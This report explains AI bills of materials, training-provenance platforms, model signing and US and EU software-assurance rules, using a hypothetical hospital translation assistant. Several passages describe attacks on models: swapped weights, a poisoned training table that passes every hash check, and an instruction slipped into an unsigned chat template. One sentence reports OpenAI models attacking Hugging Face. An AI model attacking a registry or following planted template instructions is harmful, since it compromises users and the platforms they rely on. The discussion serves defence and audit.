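| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 | 8.0 |
| Component basics | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 | 5.0 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.00 | 49.1 |

The penalty lowered the average score from 57 to 54.31. A flat 5 per cent deduction would give 54.15, so nearly every bill seems to have lost the 5 per cent for important fields, and few seem to have lost more.

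The last column is more informative. Taking 5 per cent off 49.1 gives 46.6, the lowest score in the study. A model whose publisher wrote almost nothing still gets 46.6, because the generator supplies the file's structure and can always fill in the model's name and web address. The highest score was 68.7. Erfan and colleagues call the bills "moderately complete", which seems generous when the average is only about a third of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

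### What the fields contained

Of the 97,940 bills, 71,640 (73 per cent) recorded a licence and 38,542 (39 per cent) named at least one dataset. A quarter recorded training settings, 17 per cent technical limitations and 10 per cent a safety assessment. Energy use appeared in 19 bills. On these figures, if the developer of medical-base 2 had published it on Hugging Face with a warning about dosage units, the hospital could have little confidence that the warning would reach an automatically generated bill.

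Seven model-card fields were empty in every bill:

- intended use
- ethical considerations
- how to explain the model's outputs
- how the developer trained it
- how to apply it
- performance measurements
- use of sensitive personal information

Almost every bill had a description, but only 211 (0.22 per cent) had one that went beyond placeholder text. Checking only whether the field was filled would therefore suggest that nearly all the models were described.

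About 65 per cent of the bills that linked to a paper also named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of the rest. Only 6,373 bills listed a licence, a dataset and a paper, while 18,667 listed none of the three.

Erfan and colleagues conclude that bills are strongest when a publisher supplies several of these signals together, but their figures for limitations don't fully support this. Among models with both a dataset and a paper, 84 per cent of those without a licence recorded limitations, against 37 per cent of those with one. It seems unlikely that leaving out a licence makes publishers more candid about weaknesses.

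 It is more likely that many of these 2,216 pages share a template with a section on limitations.

### Gaps in the tool and gaps on the page

A blank field can mean that the publisher wrote nothing or that the generator failed to find what the publisher wrote. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have influenced the results. The influence appears to have been large, because all but four models had a metadata score of 40 per cent, and publishers' habits vary far too much to produce such a uniform result. The seven empty fields are also suspicious, since it is hard to believe that no publisher of the 97,940 models mentioned an intended use.

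D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues (2025) built an earlier generator, ALOHA, that also reads Hugging Face pages and writes CycloneDX bills. Few publishers follow the platform's template, so they first examined the section headings on the pages of the 10,000 most downloaded models. For example, 314 pages had "Description" where the template has "Model Description". They added the common variants to ALOHA and tested it on a random sample of 312 models, each with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes.

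They also read the pages by hand to learn why fields were blank. For 78 per cent of 1,470 blank fields, the information was nowhere on the page. For 22 per cent, the publisher had put it under a heading that ALOHA did not recognise. The rest, under 1 per cent, were on pages that readers could open only after accepting conditions. The last column below adds the misplaced information to what ALOHA found.

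| Information | OWASP generator, 97,940 models | ALOHA, 312 models | Found by ALOHA or by hand, same 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Datasets | 39% | 28% | 38% |
| Description | 0.2% | 43% | 82% |
| Intended use | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Performance results | 0% | 13% | 46% |
| Environmental impact | 0.02% | 0.6% | 2% |

Descriptions are missing mostly because the tool failed to pick them up. Around four in five publishers in the ALOHA sample had described their model somewhere, but the OWASP generator seems to have missed nearly all such text. Better software would barely help with datasets. Both studies found them for a little under 40 per cent of models, and D'Avino and colleagues found none anywhere on 194 of the 312 pages. For intended use, a perfect tool would have filled about a third of the fields and left the others blank.

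The comparison is rough because the ALOHA sample is small, dates from February 2025 and contains only popular models, which probably explains its higher figure for licences. Sampling only popular models should make publishers' documentation look better than it is overall, so the lack of dataset information in the sample is stronger evidence that publishers omit it.

The two kinds of gap need different remedies. OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) promises better extraction and checking of the fields, which should help with descriptions. Information that publishers never provided is harder to recover. A machine-learning engineer at a start-up told Rajbahadur and colleagues that "we usually deprioritize documentation", and then spent a lot of time explaining things in person.

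Developers could also generate the bill themselves, while they still have the information. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) presents a generator that writes SPDX 3.0 bills and accepts plug-ins for Hugging Face and for common AI frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build and train models. According to the paper, such tools remain scarce. A developer who wants to keep the training data secret can leave it out of this kind of bill too.

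### A filled field can still be wrong

The OWASP score measures whether a field is filled in, so a publisher who names the wrong licence gets the same points as one who names the right one. A publisher who lists one small fine-tuning dataset but omits the much larger collection used to train the original model gets full credit for datasets.

Even the CycloneDX guide's sample entry for Qwen-7B contains a mistake that a check for blank fields would miss. It gives the model's training approach as "supervised", meaning that the model learned from examples labelled with the right answers. But the same entry describes a model pretrained on web pages, books and code. Such training normally involves predicting parts of the text from other parts, which the guide classes separately as "self-supervised".

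The 269 models with the top score came mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were compressed or repackaged copies. The person who uploads such a copy usually did not train the model and can only repeat what its developer published, so the copy's page can be as full as any other even if nobody has checked it.

Erfan and colleagues therefore warn buyers not to assume a bill is complete because it exists, and to check individual fields. They don't test whether the entries are true, and a scan of public pages could hardly do so. That would take evidence from the training itself, such as records that a training platform signs during training.

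### Models outside the sample

The 100-download threshold excluded about 97 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. The excluded models may well have emptier pages, though nobody has measured them this way. Text generators make up 82,591 of the remaining models, or 84 per cent, so the averages describe speech and image models less well. Erfan and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models that are private, require permission to download, or are hosted elsewhere.

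The sample doesn't include the closed commercial models that many people use every day, because their developers don't publish the weights on Hugging Face. Some of these developers produce long technical documents, so they could describe limitations and test results better than the average publisher. They are unlikely to do better on datasets, because many of the largest keep their training data secret.

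Each bill in the study also describes a single model. If medical-base 2 is on Hugging Face, the hospital's vendor could run the generator on it and get a passable start on one entry. The vendor would still have to list the libraries with an ordinary SBOM tool, write the entry for its own fine-tuned version, and ask the speech provider for the rest.

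## Replacing the maker's word with checkable records: the AIBoMGen training platform

A maker can fill in every field of a bill of materials falsely. The hospital's vendor could write that it fine-tuned its model on conversations from forty clinics when it used only one, or list a safety test that nobody ran. Signing the bill would not help much, since the signature would only show that the false claims came from the vendor.

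A buyer can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the product supplied. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that over 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, are identical to the last byte when built twice under different conditions. By contrast, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, model weights are generally not reproducible, so an auditor cannot be sure that a given set of weights came from a given set of inputs. The alternative is for someone other than the maker to watch the training while it happens.

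*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source platform, built by researchers at Ghent University, that trains a model on the maker's behalf, records the inputs and outputs, and writes and signs the bill of materials itself. This produces a *signed provenance record*, a provenance statement signed by the system that observed the step, which others can check.

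### A training job from start to finish

The platform cannot yet train anything like the hospital's translation model. Suppose instead that the vendor wants to add a small tool that predicts, from a table of past appointments, which patients will need a human interpreter. The job would go like this:

1. The vendor's engineer uploads the table, a starting model and the settings, such as the number of *epochs* (passes over the data). The engineer cannot log in to the training machine or run any other code on it.
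2. A scheduler hands the job to a *worker*, which downloads the files and trains the model inside a container, a software environment sealed off from the rest of the machine.
3. The worker notes the settings, the container's software and the computing resources that the job used.
4. After training, the worker computes SHA-256 hashes of the table, the starting model, the finished model, the logs and the test results.
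5. It puts the hashes into a signed *in-toto* record. In-toto is a free framework for documenting each step in making a piece of software, so that others can check which files went in and which came out.
6. It writes a bill in the CycloneDX format, signs that too, and stores everything.

The vendor then passes the model, the bill and the in-toto record to the hospital. The platform offers four checks. The hospital can upload the bill, and the platform will check its format, its signature and the in-toto record behind it. The hospital can also ask the platform to check the in-toto record alone, compare one file with the hash in the record, or hash every stored file again. Since the platform shares its public key, the hospital could also do the main checks on its own computer. That would be wiser, because otherwise the platform is checking records it produced itself.

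### A swapped file and a poisoned table

If an intruder breaks into the vendor's download server and replaces the tool's weights with a version that never recommends an interpreter, the hospital can detect the change by hashing the file it received and comparing the result with the hash in the signed record. The intruder cannot forge a matching record without the platform's secret key. The same check would catch the vendor if it retrained the model privately and sold the new version with the old bill of materials.

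Now suppose the company that sold the vendor its table altered it before the sale, marking every Tigrinya speaker as a patient who managed without an interpreter. The vendor unknowingly uploads the altered table. The platform hashes it, trains on it and accurately records both steps. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed record | Hash of the file under test | Result |
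|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that the intruder swapped | 7d41e0 | c09e52 | No match: the hospital rejects the file |
| Table that the seller poisoned | e5127c | e5127c | Match: the check passes |
| Weights trained on the poisoned table | 3b8fa6 | 3b8fa6 | Match: the check passes |

The hospital would install a tool that leaves Tigrinya speakers without interpreters, even though every check had passed. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that malicious but valid datasets will evade detection, because the platform does not check the data's quality or intent. Once somebody discovered the poisoning, though, anyone holding a collection of these bills could search for the table's hash and find the models trained on it.

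The platform also has no evidence of what happened to a dataset before the upload. If the vendor enters in the bill that the patients consented, the platform's signature shows that nobody has edited the entry since, but the hospital still has only the vendor's word that anyone asked them. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that matters such as consent and licensing can become "explicit, verifiable fields" in the bill, which therefore seems too strong.

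### What the platform resists, and at what cost

Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to all the files it records. They evaluate threats by working through possible attacks, and give no count of attempts or detections. The missing count hardly matters for swapped files, since a changed file will have a different hash. It matters more for attacks on the platform itself, where the defences depend on the software having no security flaws.

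| Attack | Defence | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the model, logs or bill after training | Hashes and signatures stop matching | Forgeries by someone who has stolen the platform's secret key |
| Hiding code in an uploaded model file | A safe loading mode and an isolated container | Code that the safe mode misses |
| Interfering with the training | A fixed procedure, in a read-only container with few privileges | An escape from the container, or a flaw that lets a job skip the bill |
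| Uploading bad data | Checks on the data's structure and content | Well-formed data that somebody has poisoned |
| Using a stolen login | An outside sign-in service, Microsoft's Azure | Misuse that nobody notices, because the platform has no alerts |

Making the bill added little time to training. On a machine with one consumer graphics card, five epochs of training took 13.1 seconds on average and making the bill took 0.39 seconds, about 3 per cent extra. With 100 epochs, training took 231 seconds and the bill took 0.38 seconds, under 0.2 per cent extra. The bill also took up little storage compared with the model and the dataset, though it grew slightly with larger datasets.

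The flat timing was fairly predictable, because hashing time grows with file size, and extra epochs make neither the dataset nor the model bigger. In tests of *Laminator*, a related system, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) found that hashing a 2 MB dataset took about 6 milliseconds and a 100 MB one 1.1 seconds. At the slower of those speeds, hashing a 15 GB model would take about three minutes, which is very little compared with the hours needed to train it.

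### Who has to be honest now

The hospital no longer has to trust the vendor's account of the training, but it does have to trust whoever runs the platform. The platform signs everything with one pair of keys, so a dishonest operator could sign a record of training that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. They also propose keeping the keys in dedicated secure hardware and eventually giving each organisation its own.

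The platform accepts only pre-approved jobs, which for now means classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. It does not let engineers run their own code on the worker, because they could use that code to falsify the record from inside. But most developers write their own training scripts, and the restriction excludes the vendor's main product.

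The record also covers only the training step, so it cannot show whether the hospital's server is running the model the platform trained. Nor does the platform link the bill for a fine-tuned model to the bill for its parent, so a buyer would have to trace the model's ancestry by hand. Vandendriessche and colleagues call the system a proof of concept, not for production use.

### Trusting a chip instead of an operator

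Some processors can keep part of their memory, called a *trusted execution environment*, closed even to the people who run the machine. It can also produce a signed statement of exactly which code ran inside it, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. If the vendor trained its model inside one, it could not change the record, even if it owned the computer.

Laminator does this with Intel's SGX technology. A script inside the protected area trains a model, and the chip signs the hashes of the model, its architecture, the settings and the dataset together. This added at most 0.32 per cent to the training time, but the baseline was training that already ran inside the protected area, so the figure excludes any slowdown from the protection itself. The models were also small, at most 59 MB. Training a 7.6 MB text model took 59 hours on a processor without a graphics card.

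Laminator can also produce signed statements about a private dataset. In one test, the script calculated the distribution of race and sex within each category of a dataset, and the chip signed the result. The hospital could ask for the same breakdown by language, and the vendor would not have to hand over any patient's row. The breakdown would expose the poisoned table by showing no Tigrinya speakers among the patients who had needed an interpreter, but the hospital would have to think to ask for it. Duddu and colleagues say that such a statement guarantees that a computation took place, not that it was correct.

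AICert, from Mithril Security, could handle something closer to the vendor's main product because it runs Axolotl, a tool for fine-tuning language models. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert starts a rented cloud machine from a known software image, and a security module called a TPM records hashes of the software as it loads. AICert adds hashes of the inputs and later the outputs, then requests a signed statement of all these hashes from the cloud provider. The buyer has to trust that provider and AICert's own software, which anyone can inspect. Mithril Security also tells users to check the code and data separately.

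*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a design from Intel's research arm, covers every step from data preparation to deployment. At each step, software running beside the training system hashes the inputs and outputs, and the record is signed with a key generated in Intel's TDX protected environment. Each record also contains the hash of the records for its inputs, so if the data company later rewrote its record of cleaning the medical conversations, the hash stored in the vendor's training record would no longer match. The records go into a log where entries can be added but not changed without detection.

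Atlas is designed on the assumption that the companies running the training, the sharing platforms and the makers may cheat, but that the operators of the log and the people who check the records can be trusted. In early tests on two language models, both much smaller than a modern chatbot, it added less than 8 per cent to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues also found that it was still difficult to check graphics cards, which do most of the computation in training large models. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that covers both Intel's TDX processors and NVIDIA's H100 graphics cards, so this obstacle is shrinking.

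Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided such hardware because it costs more, ties users to particular chips and has a history of security flaws. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected areas. Duddu and colleagues accept that a leaked signing key would undermine the records, but leave that problem to the manufacturers. Vandendriessche's group plans to add protected hardware later, partly so that engineers could run more of their own code.

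### Passing signed statements along a chain

TAIBOM, the proposal by Safronov and colleagues for signing and linking the hashes of data, code and weights, needs neither a special chip nor a central platform. Each organisation signs the part it is responsible for. The data company would sign the medical conversations, and the vendor would sign its training code, settings and resulting weights, with links back to the data. Each piece of code carries a list of its known security flaws. If researchers found a flaw in the training software, the hospital could follow the links to every model made with it. Most existing formats trace flaws only as far as the software package.

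However, no outside party observes the training, so the link between the weights and the data rests on the vendor's own signed statement. Safronov and colleagues assume that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. That may be enough for a buyer worried about intruders. If the buyer's concern is the vendor itself, the signature doesn't prevent a false statement, but it has some value in holding the vendor accountable in court.

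Safronov and colleagues do not yet have a procedure for withdrawing the signatures that depend on a signed dataset if it later turns out to be poisoned. They suggest that signers could hash only a sample of the blocks in very large datasets. That would save time, but if a signer hashed one block in a hundred and an intruder altered a single block, the check would have a 99 per cent chance of missing the change.

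| Design | Who vouches for the training step | Whom the buyer must trust | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The training platform | The platform's operator | About 0.4 seconds a job |
| Laminator | An Intel processor | Intel, and whoever approves the measuring scripts | Up to 0.32% of training time, excluding the protected area itself |
| AICert | A cloud provider's security module | The cloud provider and AICert's software | No figure given |
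| Atlas | An Intel processor, with a shared log | Intel, the log's operator and the people checking | Under 8% of training time |
| TAIBOM | Each organisation, for its own part | Every organisation that signs | No figure given |

All five would have accepted the poisoned table.

### Signing finished models

A simpler option is for the publisher to sign the finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025. Staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the work. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), the tool handles models of any size and format, and publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore.

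Sigstore is a free signing service that saves publishers from having to guard a secret key for years. The publisher proves its identity through an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that every training system sign its models this way by default. It also recommends that training software sign a model as soon as a developer saves it, which would leave an intruder less time to change the file before it is signed.

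OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing platform, that publishers barely notice. It signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and then displays a "signed" status. OpenSSF says that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. That holds only for users who know the name of Meta's real account, because an impostor's upload would get a valid signature under the impostor's own name.

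A valid signature therefore ties the files to an account or key holder, but does not show who trained the model or on what data. In the Kaggle design, the registry also confirms the uploader's identity, so anyone who controlled the registry might be able to sign as any of its users. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI models spent four days attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the break-in is a good reason not to assume that a registry is intact.

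There seems to be no published count of how many models are signed in 2026. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Signing looks patchy elsewhere. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and rarely the whole release. The unsigned files often include the template that wraps a user's text before it reaches the model. An intruder could add an instruction to the template without changing the hospital's signed weights, and the signature on the weights would still be valid.

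Registries could change this by requiring signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), a study that included Hugging Face, found that mandates increase the number of signatures and dedicated tools improve their quality. Publishers who start signing also tend to continue.

### The copy that people run

Even when a developer has fully signed a release, the signature may not cover the file on the hospital's server, because people often run a *quantized* copy that somebody else usually makes. A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer digits, so a large model fits on a cheaper machine.

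Quantizing is much simpler than training, so a buyer could in principle repeat it and compare the hashes, as with a Debian package. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies, and could assess 198. The original weights and other source material were available for 148 of them. None recorded enough about how the publisher had made the copy for an outsider to repeat the process reliably. This is partly because the format has no field for the software environment. Only 19 of the 198 model pages named the version of the quantizing program.

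Zero out of 198 overstates the problem, because most of the files tested could be reproduced once missing details were filled in. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the published files in four of the collections. Using only the information on the model pages, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common format. They then worked out a missing setting that affects how the program rounds numbers and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part. With these details, seven of eight files came out identical on one common type of processor, and five of eight on another. They also found a rounding setting that gave the same result on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality, though it is not the program's default.

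If publishers recorded those details, a buyer could check this one step without trusting a platform, a chip maker or a signature. The hospital's vendor could record them now by quantizing its own model and listing the settings in the bill. The check would not detect a backdoor already in the full-size weights, because it would start from those weights and the recreated copy would still match.

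## Making assurance compulsory: the American attestation form and the European Cyber Resilience Act

Signed weights, training records and published quantizing settings are all voluntary, and many publishers omit them. Governments can apply more pressure, either as customers or as lawmakers. As a customer, the US government required from 2022 that federal agencies use a company's software only if the company had formally declared that it developed software securely. It dropped the rule in January 2026. The European Union passed a law covering nearly all connected products sold in Europe, and the law takes effect in stages up to December 2027.

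### What an American supplier had to declare

Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which led to the first SBOM list, also told NIST to write guidance on secure software development and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to make sure agencies followed it. In September 2022 OMB issued memorandum M-22-18, under which an agency could use a product only if its producer had first attested to following certain practices from the NIST guidance. The rule covered firmware, operating systems, applications and cloud services, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by lawyers at Covington. In June 2023 OMB clarified in memorandum M-23-16 that the duty fell on the producer of the finished product, not the makers of its components.

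OMB and CISA released the common form in March 2024, eighteen months after the first memorandum. In June 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) began screening its new IT purchases for the requirement.

The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signs a short form stating that "to the best of my knowledge" the company "presently makes consistent use" of four sets of practices. The wording quoted here is from GSA's *Secure Software Development Attestation* (2024), the copy that the General Services Administration gave to companies whose software it used.

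| Area | What the company declares | Wording that leaves it room |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems | It separates and protects the systems where it writes and builds software, audits access to them, requires multi-factor login and watches for attacks | It encrypts passwords and similar secrets "to the extent practicable and based on risk" |
| Code and components | It uses automated tools, or something comparable, to keep its own code and outside components secure | "a good-faith effort" |
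| Provenance | It keeps provenance records for its own code and outside components | "to the greatest extent feasible" |
| Flaws | It scans for flaws continually and before each release, and accepts reports from outsiders | It has "a policy or process" for dealing with flaws before release |

A critic quoted by ReversingLabs, which sells software-scanning tools, expected producers to read such phrases in their own favour. That seems right. The hospital's vendor has never seen the training data for medical-base 2, yet it could sign the provenance line in good conscience because it has kept every record it could feasibly get. But few honest executives could have signed a form without those hedges, since hardly any company can trace all the code it uses.

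A wilfully false statement on the form could be a federal crime. The declaration also covered later versions of the product until the company told the agency that its practices had changed. A company that could not sign for everything could list the practices it lacked, explain how it limited the risk and submit a dated plan for adopting those practices. The agency then had to ask OMB for an extension or a waiver. A company could also leave the form unsigned and attach a report from an approved outside assessor.

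The form covered little of what makes up an AI system. It did not apply to open-source software that an agency downloaded itself, to anything free and publicly available, or to third-party components in a product. If the hospital had belonged to the US Department of Veterans Affairs, the vendor would have signed for the code it wrote itself. medical-base 2 would have been exempt as both a free download and a third-party component, and the form has no question about weights or training data in any case.

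### Whether the form made software safer

Nobody outside the government can tell what effect the attestation forms had. Companies uploaded them to CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, which the federal data catalogue lists as "non-public". There seems to be no published count of the forms and no study of their effect. A useful study might have compared how quickly suppliers fixed serious flaws before and after they signed.

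While the attestation form was still a draft, CISA assumed that suppliers to the Department of Homeland Security would submit 2,689 new forms a year and half as many resubmissions, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*. The final form carries an estimate of 3 hours and 20 minutes per response, including the time to gather the information. At that rate, these suppliers would spend about 13,400 hours a year on the form, less than half the time that one cabinet department spent responding to Log4Shell. If the form was a heavy burden, that was presumably mostly because companies had to change how they worked so that their chief executives could safely sign it.

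### How the duty ended

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which would have tightened the scheme. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, contractors would have had to submit attestations in machine-readable form, and the government would have validated them centrally. This might have introduced checks that the scheme had lacked.

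President Trump did not revoke the order on his first day in office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) thought this was probably because the two administrations agreed on much of cybersecurity policy. In June 2025, though, he signed Executive Order 14306, which removed the sections on attestation, as Forrester's *President Trump Amends Previous Cybersecurity Executive Orders* describes. This ended the plan to check suppliers' attestations, but suppliers still had to sign them for the next seven months because that duty rested on the 2021 order and the two OMB memoranda.

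OMB's director, Russell Vought, withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He called the attestation scheme "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also argued that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored the danger of insecure hardware.

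"Unproven" is fair, given how little the government published. But Vought gave no evidence that suppliers had cut spending on security to pay for paperwork, so his claim about priorities is unproven too. The argument about hardware is odd, because although the old rule did concentrate on how companies write software, the obvious remedy would have been to add a rule for hardware. Kovacs, in *White House Scraps ‘Burdensome’ Software Security Rules*, reported that the new memorandum widens agencies' focus to hardware threats. Under it, agencies are to keep a hardware inventory, write hardware policies, and consider a 2023 CISA framework for hardware bills of materials. They could already do all of this under the old memoranda.

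The case for tailoring the form to each department is stronger. A bad component could do more harm in a department that runs air traffic control than in one that publishes crop statistics, but a single form sets the same requirements for both departments' suppliers.

Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and write assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the common form, and their contracts may require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. OMB pointed them to CISA's draft list of minimum elements for an SBOM, which CISA has since completed. For a cloud platform, the contract should ask for an SBOM of the live system that customers use. This would help a buyer of the hospital's speech service, whose software can change without notice. The memorandum does not cover models or datasets, so an agency that wants an AIBOM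 has to write that clause itself.

Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warned that contractors can no longer rely on one federal framework and will have to check each agency's requirements. Covington's lawyers, writing on Inside Government Contracts, were unsure whether or how quickly agencies would develop their own processes, and advised companies not to treat the memorandum as permission to neglect security. A vendor that sells to twenty agencies could face twenty questionnaires, which would be more burdensome than the form they replaced, or none, which would leave the government with less assurance than it had. Many agencies may keep the common form because it already exists.

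### The defence track and the 2026 order on AI

Congress has been stricter with the armed forces' suppliers. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as poisoned data and tampering, and to build it into its procurement rules. The framework is meant to extend the department's existing schemes, including its certification programme for contractors. Because section 1513 is addressed to the department, a supplier has no obligations under it until the department changes its rules or its contracts.

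In June 2026 the president also signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Friedman and Leiserson cite it as an example of governments acting on AI risk, but they do not say that it requires suppliers to record their components. They propose wording that would create such a requirement, which suggests, but does not prove, that the order did not.

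### What the European law demands

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to almost any software or hardware sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. A manufacturer must release its product without known exploitable flaws, set it up securely by default, and handle flaws for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Security updates must generally be free.

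The Act differs most from the American form in how it treats components made by others. Signatories in the United States promised to take care with them. Under the Act, the manufacturer must handle flaws in the finished product "including its components", even if unpaid volunteers wrote the component. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Companies that patched Log4j for themselves in 2021 had no such duty to report flaws to its volunteers or share fixes with them.

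Every manufacturer must also draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. It must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", the same first layer as the American list of 2021, so a manufacturer could comply even if its SBOM missed a deeply nested copy of Log4j. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can specify the format and contents in more detail.

The buyer also has no right to see the bill of materials. The manufacturer may keep it private, though market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can demand it when they need it to check compliance. If the hospital wants a copy, it has to negotiate for one, much as an American agency now does.

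### Who checks the product

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of most products assesses its own work, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The Act treats listed categories more strictly, as the following table shows. A *notified body* is an independent assessor that a member state has approved.

| Category | Examples | Who assesses it |
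|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Anything the Act does not list | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers, smart-home virtual assistants | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised European standards or holds a suitable certificate; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines or containers, tamper-resistant chips | A notified body or a European certification scheme |
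| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways, hardware security boxes | A European certification scheme if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

When a notified body examines a design, it reviews the technical file and tests samples of critical parts. It can instead audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, which includes visiting the manufacturer's premises. Manufacturers of open-source products in the two "important" classes may assess their own products if they publish the technical file.

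A product's category depends on its core function, even if it contains a listed part. The software that runs containers is a class II product, but the hospital's assistant does not become one by running in a container. The list covers a voice assistant that switches on a family's lights but not one that translates a doctor's instructions about insulin, because it was drawn up to deal with cyber-security risk in widely used technology. A CE mark alone does not show that an outsider has tested the product.

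Europe therefore relies on manufacturers' declarations about as heavily as the United States did, but it backs them with different obligations and powers. The manufacturer has to keep the file for at least ten years, and authorities can request it and have a product withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *Client Alert* (2026). On paper, the Act thus meets two of Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for accepting a supplier's own declaration, but whether it meets them in practice will depend on how many files the authorities examine.

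### Reporting within 24 hours

The Act became law in December 2024, and its duties arrive in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for approving notified bodies |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2026 | Target for member states to have enough notified bodies |
| 11 December 2027 | Everything else, including the SBOM |

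The European Commission confirmed the September and 2027 dates when it issued non-binding guidance in July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Reporting started on time, as The Brussels Times noted that September in *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Its final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the update system, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. The manufacturer sends all of these to ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, and a national response team through one website that ENISA runs. It also has to tell affected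 users how to protect themselves.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as under the Chinese two-day rule, government agencies may learn of a flaw before anyone has repaired it. The European duty is much narrower because it covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting. Alibaba's engineer found Log4Shell by searching for flaws, and the Act does not require manufacturers to report flaws found that way unless someone is exploiting them. A national team can also, on security grounds, delay passing a report to other countries' teams, under detailed conditions that the European Commission adopted in December 2025.

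The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before the full Act applies. Those products are otherwise exempt unless the manufacturer makes a *substantial modification*, a change that affects compliance with the security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The definition matters for AI products because vendors update them often. If the hospital's vendor fine-tunes its model on new drug names in 2028, it can probably argue that the assistant is still the old product. But letting the assistant write directly into patients' records looks like a new purpose. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidance made the manufacturer responsible for showing that an update was not substantial.

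Many companies may not know about the Cyber Resilience Act. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with it, up from the year before. Greenbone sells tools for finding flaws and benefits from alarm about the deadline, but it did not conduct the survey.

### How the Act treats products that contain AI

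The Act has no separate regime for AI, so it treats a translation assistant like any other product. Its text, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code", a component as software or hardware, and an SBOM as a list of the components in a product's software. These definitions leave the same gap for model weights and datasets as the July 2026 American list.

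The gap is smaller for the other duties. The Act defines a vulnerability as any weakness of the product that a cyber threat can exploit. If researchers found a backdoor in medical-base 2, the assistant would have such a weakness regardless of its origin, and the vendor would probably have to deal with it. The developer who gave the weights away might have no duties under the Act, which generally excludes free software that earns its maker no money.

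It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the speech service. An online service counts as part of a product only if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and it was developed by the manufacturer or under the manufacturer's responsibility. The hospital's vendor rents a service that another company designed for all its customers, so the service falls outside the Act. A separate EU directive on network security applies to many such cloud providers, but it governs how they run their systems and doesn't entitle the hospital to a list of what is in them. The boundary for stand-alone online services is unsettled, according to an article on Mondaq.

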